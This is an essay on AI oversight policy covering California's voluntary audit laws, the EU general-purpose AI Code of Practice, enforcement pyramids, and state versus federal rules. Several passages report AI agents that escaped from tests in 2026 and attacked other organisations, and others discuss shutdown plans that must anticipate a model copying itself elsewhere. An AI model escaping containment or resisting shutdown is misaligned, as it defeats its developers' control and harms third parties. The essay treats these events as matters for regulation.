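SB 813 does not require any company to hire an IVO or undergo an audit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm writing on Mondaq calls the phrase unclear but says it may let courts treat an audit as a mitigating factor. An audit could presumably also help the person suing, for example if it found a fault that the company didn't fix.

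The companion law, AB 1405, applies to a wider group of auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the state. A covered audit checks the internal controls that a company needs in order to comply with California law, so a safety test unrelated to any state legal requirement seems to fall outside the rule.

According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), registered auditors must follow these independence rules, among others:

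- They may not audit a company if they have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, though reasonable pay for the audit does not count as one.
- They may not audit systems or controls that they helped to design or run.
- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, held a job at the company with major responsibility for what the audit covers.
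- The people conducting an audit may not seek or accept a job with the company while they are working on it.

The last rule is weaker than in an earlier version, which would have made an auditor wait 12 months before joining the company. An individual auditor can now accept a job there as soon as the audit is over. Licensed accountants can instead satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's standards.

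The auditor must give the company a signed report that lists any deficiencies and, where appropriate, ways to fix them. The report must also describe the audit's limits, including any gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. This would show a careful reader that a company had withheld something, but the law neither requires anyone to publish the report nor entitles the auditor to more access.

Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct through the agency's website, and auditors may not retaliate against employees who do so. The agency can investigate, remove the auditor from the registry and refer the case to the attorney general. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

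Nine days after signing the two laws, Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which moved the deadline for the IVO criteria from 1 January 2028 to 1 May 2027, and the opening of the auditor registry from 1 January 2029 to 1 December 2027. The order did not change the date on which registration becomes compulsory, so registration will be voluntary for the first 13 months.

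The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom issues executive order to accelerate independent oversight* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the absence of federal action as reasons for acting quickly. In the order, Newsom also asked for recommendations by 16 November 2026 on further changes, including whether large frontier developers should have to host IVOs inside their labs. Two years earlier, he had vetoed a tougher bill containing some of the measures under consideration, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

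### How close the law comes to the theory

California has created the licence but left out most of what gives a licence its force in Hadfield and Clark's proposal.

| Feature | Regulatory market | California's 2026 laws |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Government sets a number or principle that companies must achieve | None set; the criteria concern the verifier |
| Duty to hire a verifier | Every company in the field | None |
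| Basis for approval | Evidence that the verifier's methods achieve the outcome | Expertise, methods, staff and independence |
| Power over companies | Verifier imposes requirements and collects fines | Auditor reports deficiencies and may suggest remedies |
| Loss of approval | Clients' results fall short | Misconduct, conflicts of interest or doubtful competence |
| Government's own checks | Regular measurement of results | Review of applications, annual reports and complaints |

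The lack of a duty to be audited matters most because a company that expects a bad result can avoid an audit. Companies that volunteer will probably be the more careful ones, or those most worried about lawsuits. In California, a strict verifier's clients can switch to another verifier or drop verification altogether, whereas in a regulatory market they can only switch to another licensed verifier.

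The payment rule is sensible because it stops a company from paying only for a favourable report. But it resembles the flat payment in Bova and colleagues' model, under which a careless verifier earns more than a careful one. The risk of losing the designation might deter carelessness, but only if the agency can discover that an IVO has missed something. Neither law requires the agency to repeat an IVO's tests or check a sample of its audits. Reputation may help, especially if courts learn to distrust certain IVOs, but it will take years to form.

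The 2025 bill was closer to the theory in one respect, because it would have let the attorney general revoke an MRO's designation if a system the MRO had certified caused significant harm. The enacted law does not list this as a ground for revocation, although the agency could treat a disaster as evidence of incompetence. The agency could also set stricter criteria than the minimum, and whether it does will be clearer when it publishes them in 2027.

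### The argument for building the profession first

Supporters would answer that a state cannot sensibly require companies to hire auditors who don't exist yet. California's other AI bills lend this some weight. Both SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, and a law on companion chatbots lost their audit requirements before they passed. In a letter opposing AB 1405, business groups including the Chamber of Commerce and TechNet called the AI auditing system "virtually non-existent", with no comprehensive standards for audits or for auditors' conduct. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of rules about who may conduct them and how. If so, the two laws remove an obstacle, and a later law could make audits compulsory.

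The philanthropic group Omidyar Network (2026) supported the bills as complementary measures. Another supporter, the Alliance for Secure AI, argued that technical requirements written into a statute may be obsolete before they take effect, whereas independent experts can keep updating theirs. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued for outside checks because the state cannot expect industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

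Anthropic and OpenAI have both endorsed independent audits, but neither appears among SB 813's registered supporters in the Assembly committee's July analysis. They did publicly back Illinois's SB 315, which requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to check whether they comply with the law. Developers must give the auditor access to all the material it reasonably needs and publish a summary of the findings.

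In 2024 Anthropic favoured developing third-party testing gradually, because nobody yet knew what the right standards were. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted compulsory testing by qualified third parties and a power to block or reverse the release of models that failed. Anthropic's accompanying framework would let evaluators see a developer's unredacted risk report, use its most capable models and publish their disagreements with the report. Government or a pooled fund would help pay the evaluators so that they did not depend on any one developer. California's laws contain none of these provisions.

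The trade association TechNet opposed SB 813 throughout. In 2025 it wanted California to rely on established standards bodies, a practice Hadfield and Clark consider undemocratic. In 2026 it pointed to similar but distinct schemes in Ohio and Connecticut and warned that companies would face several incompatible sets of "best practices". The final law partly addresses this complaint. It directs the agency to follow existing audit standards where practicable and to accept audits that companies have already commissioned for similar purposes, provided they meet its requirements. Since no company has to hire an IVO, the immediate burden on developers is small.

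A single national licence would deal with TechNet's complaint more fully. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft federal bill that would require large frontier developers to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. The IVO would see unredacted records and assess whether the developer's safety measures were adequate. A federal centre would receive the results, refer possible violations to the attorney general and revoke the licences of IVOs that broke the rules. The draft is much closer to a regulatory market than California's law, though IVOs would still be judged on whether they followed its requirements rather than whether their clients' systems caused less harm.

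## The case for binding public standards drafted with outside groups

The White House Accord and California's two audit laws both depend on companies choosing to let outsiders in. Supporters of binding public standards worry about the companies that refuse. In June 2025 an expert group told Governor Newsom that AI developers do not always volunteer information about their safety practices and pre-release tests (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, said it had received only "limited access" for a 2024 evaluation. A public authority can order a company to hand over its records and can fine or stop a company that disobeys.

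Fines do little to deter breaches that regulators are unlikely to discover. Suppose a company with annual turnover of €50 billion could save €400 million by skipping tests that the law requires. The European Union can fine AI developers up to 3% of turnover, or €1.5 billion in this case. If the regulator has a 20% chance of discovering the breach, the expected fine is at most €300 million, so the company still gains by skipping the tests. At 40%, the expected fine could reach €600 million, more than the company would save.

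Public authorities know less about the technology than the companies they oversee, and they may come to serve those companies, a problem political scientists call capture. Supporters of binding public standards want outside groups to help with both problems. Researchers and engineers can supply technical knowledge, while unions and campaigners can raise the alarm when officials become too friendly with a company.

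### Tripartism and the enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the classic version of this argument and starts from a dilemma. A regulator that punishes every fault antagonises companies that were trying to comply, and those companies stop volunteering information. But if a regulator only persuades, less scrupulous companies will ignore it.

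Ayres and Braithwaite propose that a regulator start with persuasion and escalate only when it fails. The steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, suspension of the company's licence and finally loss of the licence. They draw these as a pyramid because a regulator should use the lower steps far more often than the higher ones. With the retailer whose AI agent can delete records that have no backup, an inspector would first explain the problem and agree a date for fixing it. If the retailer missed that date, the regulator would issue a warning, then a fine, then an order to switch the agent off. If the retailer fixed the fault at any stage, the regulator would go back to persuasion.

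Intermediate sanctions make a regulator's threats believable. A regulator whose only sanction is to ban a product that millions of people use will not impose it over a missing test report, and the company knows that. The most severe sanction matters too, because companies cooperate more readily with milder measures when they know how far the regulator can go.

Persuasion works best when the same officials deal with the same company for years, but those conditions also make it easier for the company to capture the regulator. Ayres and Braithwaite therefore propose "tripartism", which brings in a public interest group, such as a union or an environmental organisation, as a third party. The group gets all the information that the regulator has, a seat in negotiations between the regulator and the company, and the same right as the regulator to sue or prosecute. The company then gains much less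 from winning over the regulator, because the group can still take it to court.

The group might itself be captured, or might be so hostile that it wrecks sensible agreements. Ayres and Braithwaite's main protection is to let rival groups compete for the role if the current one does it badly. AI adds a difficulty, because a regulator's files may describe how to defeat a model's safeguards or how a model could help someone build a weapon. Sharing everything with every member of a campaign group would be reckless, so a version for AI would probably have to admit only a few vetted people.

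### The European Code of Practice

The EU has made the most thorough attempt to draft AI safety rules with outside groups. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI rests on the AI Act, a law passed in 2024. Article 53 requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly those that could cause large-scale harm. These providers must evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act as passed presumed that a model posed systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

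The Act says little about how to do these things, and the Code supplies the detail. Under this arrangement, called co-regulation, a public authority sets the duty by law, and companies and others help write the practices that satisfy it. Companies don't have to sign the Code, but those that don't must show in some other way that they comply with the Act. Signing means less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. However, the safety chapter of the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

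The Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened the drafting in September 2024 with nearly 1,000 participants. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they included model developers, companies that build on those models, industry associations, civil society groups, copyright holders and academics. Four working groups covered transparency and copyright, the assessment of systemic risk, technical ways of reducing it, and governance. The AI Office chose the chairs from independent experts who had applied. Matthias Samwald and Yoshua Bengio, both AI researchers, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired the three safety groups.

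The chairs wrote the drafts, and after each one participants could comment in meetings or send written comments within two weeks. The second draft appeared in December 2024 and the third in March 2025. The AI Office had hoped to finish in May but published the final Code on 10 July, about three weeks before the Act's duties for these models began.

### What the safety chapter requires

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, called the Safety and Security chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects frontier developers to test and secure their models. To see how the chapter's ten commitments work, suppose a developer is training a model that may turn out to be good at breaking into computer networks.

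The developer first writes a Safety and Security Framework explaining how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable. For hacking, it must define measurable levels of capability. The first might be exploiting known flaws, the second finding new flaws in ordinary business software, and the third breaking into a power company without human help. At least one level must be beyond what the current model can do. The developer must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest level its models have reached so far. The AI Office gets the Framework, unredacted, within five business days of its approval.

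The next commitments cover identifying and analysing risks. Every developer must consider four risks and look for others. The four are cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, the developer writes scenarios, gathers outside information such as incident records, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must be at least "state-of-the-art" and include open-ended exploration, which might reveal abilities that nobody thought to test for.

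The developer then decides whether to go ahead, applying a safety margin partly because its tests may have understated what the model can do. If the risk is unacceptable, the developer must respond, for example by withholding, restricting or recalling the model. It must also add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Two further commitments deal with these safeguards. One covers the model's behaviour and who can use it, for example by opening it at first only to vetted users. The other requires protection against theft, which a developer may skip if anyone can already download a more capable model.

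Developers should give the AI Office a Model Report by the time the model goes on the market. The report resembles a safety case in that it justifies the claim that the risks are acceptable and describes the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail. It must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can look at what the model did as well as its scores. If the AI Office believes the developer is acting in good faith, it can accept an interim report and wait up to 15 business days for the full one. Developers must update the report when something undermines its reasoning, and usually at least every six months for their most capable models.

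After release, the developer must monitor the model and give independent evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally may not delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days. The chapter recommends that a committee of the company's board oversee the risks and that an executive who does not run research or products monitor them. The White House Accord provides for a similar committee.

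The incident rules are the most exact part of the chapter.

| Result of the model's involvement | Deadline for the first report, from when the developer learns of that involvement |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

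The developer must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analyzing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. The last commitment covers record-keeping and requires developers to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports where necessary to assess or reduce risk.

Much of this is demanding, but the developer still chooses its own definition of acceptable risk. Two companies could test equally capable models equally well and reach opposite decisions. The AI Office can challenge a weak justification, which no one can do under the Accord. But Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark argue that elected governments should decide how much risk the public accepts, and their argument applies here too.

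### Who influenced the Code

Companies had better access to the chairs than other participants did. In each drafting round the AI Office invited model providers to separate workshops with the chairs, in addition to the general meetings. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained in *Coded for Privileged Access* (2025) that this gave large American developers a privileged position, while civil society groups had to compete for attention in crowded online meetings.

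The Commission explained that providers are the Code's "main addressees" and that the AI Office was making the discussions transparent. This is a good reason to consult developers closely, since the people who will run a test are likely to know whether it is feasible. The case for meeting them separately is weaker, because a few researchers or campaigners could have attended the same workshops and questioned what the companies said.

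The drafts of the Code contain some evidence of who won. The second draft required every provider of the most advanced models to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination, but the third moved it to a list of risks that providers might consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had worked on the AI Act protested. In the final Code, the campaigners recovered part of what they had lost. Discrimination stayed off the compulsory list, but harm to fundamental rights became one of the types of risk that developers must examine when they look for further risks.

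Such changes are hard to attribute to anyone in particular. In the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the chairs warned that they might later drop a suggestion they had accepted, and that they might not yet have got to the passages they had left unchanged. The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attributes its revisions to a thorough review of everyone's feedback.

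Another way to look for influence is to compare the Code with companies' existing practices. In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the third draft's safety measures with leading developers' published policies. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. The United States shows a similar pattern. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report by the Washington think tank CSIS, finds that the strictest state bills on frontier AI failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law.

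The overlap between the rules and existing company practice could mean that companies lobbied the rules down to what they already did, or that the chairs picked practices they knew were workable. Even a rule that copies current practice has some value, because a company can legally drop a voluntary policy when a competitor gets ahead, but not a compulsory one.

### Who writes Europe's technical standards

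For "high-risk" uses of AI such as hiring software, the EU's AI Act relies instead on technical standards from two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, which work through a joint committee called JTC 21. Once the Commission accepts a standard, the law presumes that a company following it has met the requirements the standard covers.

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory counted 143 members of this committee. More than half worked for companies or consultancies, and only about a tenth represented civil society. The count somewhat overstates the companies' formal power, because national standards bodies cast the votes that adopt a standard. But most of the influence lies in the drafting, and a large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years. Few charities can afford that, though the EU funds some organisations that represent consumers and workers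 in standardisation.

The standards are also late, which was one reason the EU postponed most of its high-risk rules to December 2027. The Code was only about two months late, which suggests that independent chairs with a deadline can work faster than a committee that needs broad agreement.

### Who signed, and how enforcement stands

By September 2026 the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek were not on the list either.

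Meta refused to sign the European text, but its head, Mark Zuckerberg, later drafted the voluntary White House Accord. Microsoft and Amazon signed the European text but not the Accord. Meta is still bound by the AI Act, whereas Microsoft and Amazon have no obligations under the Accord.

The Commission could not enforce the duties on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they began. For models already on the market when the duties began, enforcement starts in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI providers, describes the AI Office's approach during the first year as very cooperative. He dates the first formal requests for information to 24 August, but Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act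 Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Some of the requests went to leading developers and covered security, external testing, and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The method resembles the one Ayres and Braithwaite describe, and the Commission's powers match most of their pyramid.

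| Step in the pyramid | Nearest EU power over general-purpose models | Known use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Informal talks about compliance | Yes, especially before August 2026 |
| Warning | Formal request for information, with fines for misleading answers | Yes, from August 2026 |
| Closer investigation | The AI Office evaluates the model itself | No |
| Civil fine | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | No |
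| Criminal prosecution | None | – |
| Loss of licence | Order to restrict or withdraw the model | No |

The AI agents that escaped from tests in 2026 have given the Commission its hardest cases so far. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, Yicai, 2026). In November Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said that OpenAI and Anthropic had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had heard of some incidents from the press. She added that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, ECO, 2026). A few days earlier, the AI Office had asked both companies how many incidents there had been and which had happened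 in Europe.

Under a duty to report, a company can disclose only the incidents it has noticed. A fine for late reporting will not help if the company never saw the incident, which strengthens the argument for compulsory monitoring and outside testing.

The scope of the AI Act is also disputed. Some lawyers argue that it covers only models on the market, and these agents escaped during testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official as saying that the Act does not apply during testing but does once a model gets out and affects the EU market. Companies that signed the Code accepted that risk assessment should continue throughout development, including before release, but the Code is voluntary and cannot give the Commission powers beyond those in the Act.

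On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. According to its unnamed sources, the escapes might count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, a question a court may have to settle. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies. Both companies had signed the Code before their agents attacked other organisations, so signing was not enough to prevent harm. These incidents cannot show whether there would have been more without the Code.

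Outside groups have a much smaller part in enforcement than they had in drafting. Anyone can complain to the AI Office, and it has a confidential channel for whistleblowers. A panel of 60 independent scientists advises it, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But the AI Office chairs a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code, and the taskforce's other members are the companies that signed it. No union or campaign group receives the unredacted Model Reports, joins the talks between the AI Office and a developer, or can prosecute a developer under the Act if the AI Office does nothing. Tripartism would require all three of these rights, which matter most when a regulator is reluctant to act. The Commission might be reluctant, given that President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

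### California's proposal for stronger public powers

In November 2026 California's government proposed powers that go beyond the EU's in several ways. Its report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and Governor Newsom released it two days later. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, including Hadfield. The plan keeps the licensed verifiers of her regulatory markets and corrects some omissions in SB 813, the state's law on voluntary audits.

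Under the plan, the state would set baseline standards for safety, security and transparency, and large frontier developers would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and use. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* reports that licensed verifiers would turn the standards into test procedures and give the state their unredacted findings. The burden of proof would fall on the developer. According to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, a court could bar a developer that failed to show compliance from developing further models until it did.

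The report also suggests that the state consider assigning verifiers to companies. METR employee Rif Saurous told a state Senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies so that they can keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. If the state assigned the work, a strict verifier would have less reason to fear losing clients.

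Developers would have to report most critical incidents within 48 hours, compared with 15 days under current state law and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU Code. They would have to report any loss of control, even one that harmed nobody, so the state would also learn of near misses.

The best-known proposal is an emergency shutdown power. Every large developer would need a tested plan for shutting down its models and would have to look for ways the plan could fail, such as a model copying itself elsewhere. State officials could order a shutdown if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control, and if the company was not already acting. The order would take effect at once, but the company could ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the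 order once it had passed. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate and update its safety guidance.

This power would do little in an emergency that lasts minutes, because no state official could gather compelling evidence that fast. It would mainly be useful against a company that saw the danger and refused to stop, or that could no longer stop.

The remaining proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs its own successor without human input. Developers would report every quarter how they divide their computing power, including the share used by AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. The rule will be difficult to draft because, Wiblin warns, companies might relabel research as something else. A percentage cap would also allow more of this research as a company grows. Under a 20% cap,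 a company with a million chips could use 200,000 of them for this research, or 400,000 if it doubled its stock.

None of this is law. Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January 2027, has endorsed the standards, verification, incident reporting and shutdown power, but did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report. Anthropic said it was encouraged that the report advanced the discussion of independent evaluation. Companies could challenge the eventual law in court on free speech or due process grounds, or because it regulates conduct outside California.

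The plan gives outsiders a smaller role than the EU's drafting process did. Three of its four advisers are academics and the fourth is a former technology executive. None represents a union or a residents' group. The report also deals only with catastrophic risk, which state law defines as a single event that could kill more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in theft or damage. It leaves out discrimination, job losses and harm to children's mental health. The advisers argue that a corps of qualified auditors would later make those harms easier to assess too, but outside groups might well have set different priorities if they had helped draft the plan.

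### Do public rules age too quickly?

Opponents object that AI changes faster than governments can legislate. The dispute over escaped agents supports this objection, because the AI Act mostly regulated models that companies put on the market, and two years after it passed, some of the most alarming incidents involved models still in testing. California would not necessarily be faster. By default, a law it passes in 2027 will take effect in January 2028. Wiblin, who supports the plan, fears that AI systems could be doing nearly all the work of building their successors by the summer of 2027. An urgent law could take effect on signature but would need a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session would need only a simple majority but would take effect about three months after the session ended.

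Supporters of public standards reply that the statute should contain only the duty and leave the methods to documents that are easier to change. The Code largely works this way. Developers must reassess their Frameworks at least every 12 months, and sooner after a serious incident or a major change in a model's abilities. Because the Code requires "state-of-the-art" tests without naming any, a better test can become the expected one without a vote in parliament. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, instead directs the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, using advice from several kinds of stakeholder, according to the Governor of California (2025).

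But with flexible wording, the Code may not require a precaution that all the leading developers neglect. Where it requires only "appropriate" safeguards, a developer may rely on best practice, which the glossary defines as the methods that providers themselves accept as best. A regulator needs its own experts to notice such gaps, and those experts need access to the models.

Flexible methods also cannot widen a duty that is too narrow. The AI Office can expect better tests next year without an amendment to the AI Act. But if a court rules that the Act does not cover models in testing, revising the Code will not change that, and the EU will have to legislate again.

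## The case for state and local rules, and for a single national rule

California's plan would govern AI models that people use in every other state. Supporters of state and local rules accept this because Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law. Opponents want one set of rules for a product that companies sell nationwide.

### Rules made close to the people affected

People who live or work near an AI system often notice what a distant regulator would miss. Teachers know whether pupils ask a homework chatbot for medical advice, and wheelchair users know where delivery robots block the pavement. Local officials are also easier to reach with complaints. A resident can speak at the next council meeting and vote against the councillors at the next election, whereas each member of the US House of Representatives answers to roughly 760,000 people.

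Local rules also let governments try different methods and copy the ones that work. Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, called the states "laboratories of democracy" at a Washington debate on 1 December 2026. But in May 2026 Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI law, which had not yet taken effect, with a weaker law based on notices. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Because the original law never took effect, nobody will find out whether those requirements would have reduced harm.

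The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, developed much of the theory behind this argument. In what she called polycentric governance, several decision-making bodies make rules within their own overlapping domains and learn from each other's mistakes. *Beyond Markets and States* (2010) reviews her early evidence, which came from American police departments. Small and medium-sized departments generally did at least as well as large ones at patrolling and answering calls, but crime laboratories worked better on a larger scale. Polycentric governance therefore means giving each job to a body of a suitable size, which isn't always a local one.

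Ostrom did not think such systems worked everywhere. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she studied fisheries, forests and irrigation systems that their users had managed for generations. The ones that lasted had clear boundaries and rules that suited local conditions. The people affected could help change the rules, monitors answered to the users, penalties started small, and disputes were cheap to settle. Higher levels of government respected the users' right to organise, and larger systems were organised in several layers. In *A Polycentric Approach for Coping with Climate Change* (2009) she warned about inconsistent policies, free-riding and "leakage", in which a harmful activity moves to a place with weaker rules.

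AI systems in use meet these conditions better than AI systems in development. Farmers who share an irrigation channel can see who takes too much water, and a city can similarly watch how its own staff use a chatbot, but it cannot watch a training run in another state. Leakage is also a bigger problem in development, because a developer can move a training run to a distant data centre, while a school that uses AI has to stay near its pupils.

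### What a city or county can do

American cities and counties get their powers from their states, which can take them back. In California, for example, state agencies decide whether robotaxis may operate. Within those limits, local authorities have several ways to influence AI:

- As buyers, they can refuse a product or write safety terms into the contract.
- Through permits, they can decide whether a delivery robot may use the pavement, and at what hours.
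- Through land-use rules, they can decide whether a company may build a data centre.
- They can pass ordinances, as New York City did with its hiring-audit law.
- They can set up public boards to review systems before a department uses them.

A single city is usually too small a customer to dictate terms. San José, California, ran into this problem when it asked suppliers for more information about privacy and data use, and in 2023 it started the GovAI Coalition, according to the City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. By March 2024, more than 150 local, county and state agencies had joined, and the coalition had published purchasing documents that any public agency could use. A Carnegie Endowment article (2024), co-written by someone who worked for San José, considered two of them critical, a standard set of contract clauses and the AI FactSheet, on which a supplier gives technical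 details of its system. The coalition's later templates include an incident response plan and a form for assessing an algorithm's effects.

Agencies save a lot of work by sharing reviews. If 150 agencies each spent 40 hours examining the same product, they would spend 6,000 hours, or about three working years for one person, when one agency could do the job for all of them. The coalition has little money. In April 2026, San José's council voted to turn it into an independent nonprofit, with a $150,000 grant to pay for the change, according to Macasero in The Mercury News.

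Some suppliers appear to have responded. Slides from a GovAI Coalition meeting include congratulations to the "first vendors practicing transparency", among them Citibot, which makes chatbots for local governments. The companies changed their practice by disclosing information in a common format, but this doesn't show that they made their products safer. A supplier also has a reason to write a FactSheet as an advertisement, while the agency needs it to reveal weaknesses, so the agency still needs someone who can tell when an answer is evasive.

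In 2019 San Francisco went further and banned its own departments, including the police, from using facial recognition. It also set conditions for other surveillance technology, such as licence-plate readers. A department must write a policy on what the technology is for, who may see the data and how long it will keep them. The elected Board of Supervisors must approve the policy, and the department must report on the technology every year. The city could correct mistakes quickly. The ban had covered city employees' iPhones, which used facial recognition to unlock, and the supervisors amended the ordinance within months.

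The ban seems to have changed police behaviour, although officers found a way round it. The Washington Post's *These cities bar facial recognition tech. Police still found ways to access it* (2024) reported that San Francisco police had asked outside agencies to run at least five searches, none of which produced a match. That is few for a large city over about five years, but the count covers only searches the police acknowledged. The searches also illustrate Ostrom's leakage, since the technology was available just outside the city's boundary. Direct accountability can create safeguards, but it can also weaken them. In March 2024, San Francisco's voters let police use new surveillance technology for up to a year before seeking approval of a policy.

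Local voters have more leverage over the industry through land use than through buying, because AI companies need sites for their computers. On 3 November 2026 Americans voted on 41 local data-centre measures in 10 states, by CNBC's count. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports that they rejected the industry's position in nearly all of them. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents objected to higher utility bills, water use and air pollution.

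These are good reasons to oppose a building, but they have little to do with how engineers test or contain a model. A town could try to make a building permit depend on safety practices, but the company that owns a data centre often rents the computers to others, and a developer that disliked the terms could train elsewhere. A building permit also lasts for decades, while the models running inside may change every few months. Voters did send a national message. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidates. The question combined the two subjects, so the result doesn't show how many of those voters were thinking about AI safety.

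### The argument for one national rule

Companies train a model once and sell it everywhere. Suppose Illinois required developers to remove certain virology papers from their training data. No company would pay for a second training run just for Illinois, so people in Texas would get the same altered model without having voted for the legislators who made the rule. The argument from accountability then supports a national rule, because Congress is the only American legislature that everyone affected helps elect.

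Different states' rules can also conflict. Matt Schruers heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents technology companies. At the December debate, he gave the example of online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal information they may collect or keep to do so. He also warned that states might define AI products differently, and that small businesses, which are hit hardest by compliance costs, might withdraw from some states.

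Rules that differ are less of a problem than rules that conflict. New York requires frontier developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and California allows 15 days. A company that reports everything within 72 hours meets both deadlines, so the second law adds some paperwork but doesn't require a second safety programme. A company cannot comply with both laws when one requires what the other forbids. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, want states to pioneer new policies while harmonising them to reduce the burden on developers.

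Small governments also lack experts, and even large cities struggle. In *Municipal surveillance regulation and algorithmic accountability* (2019), Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft studied Seattle's surveillance ordinance and found notable cases in which city employees did not recognise that the tools they were reviewing relied on algorithms or machine learning. Staff who make that mistake are unlikely to be able to judge whether a developer has contained a frontier model.

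National expertise is also uneven. The federal centre that tests new AI models gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Congress could fund the centre properly, and the National Security Agency (NSA), which spies on foreign communications and protects government systems, knows far more about hacking than any city does. A national rule makes it possible to concentrate experts in one place, but only if the government hires them.

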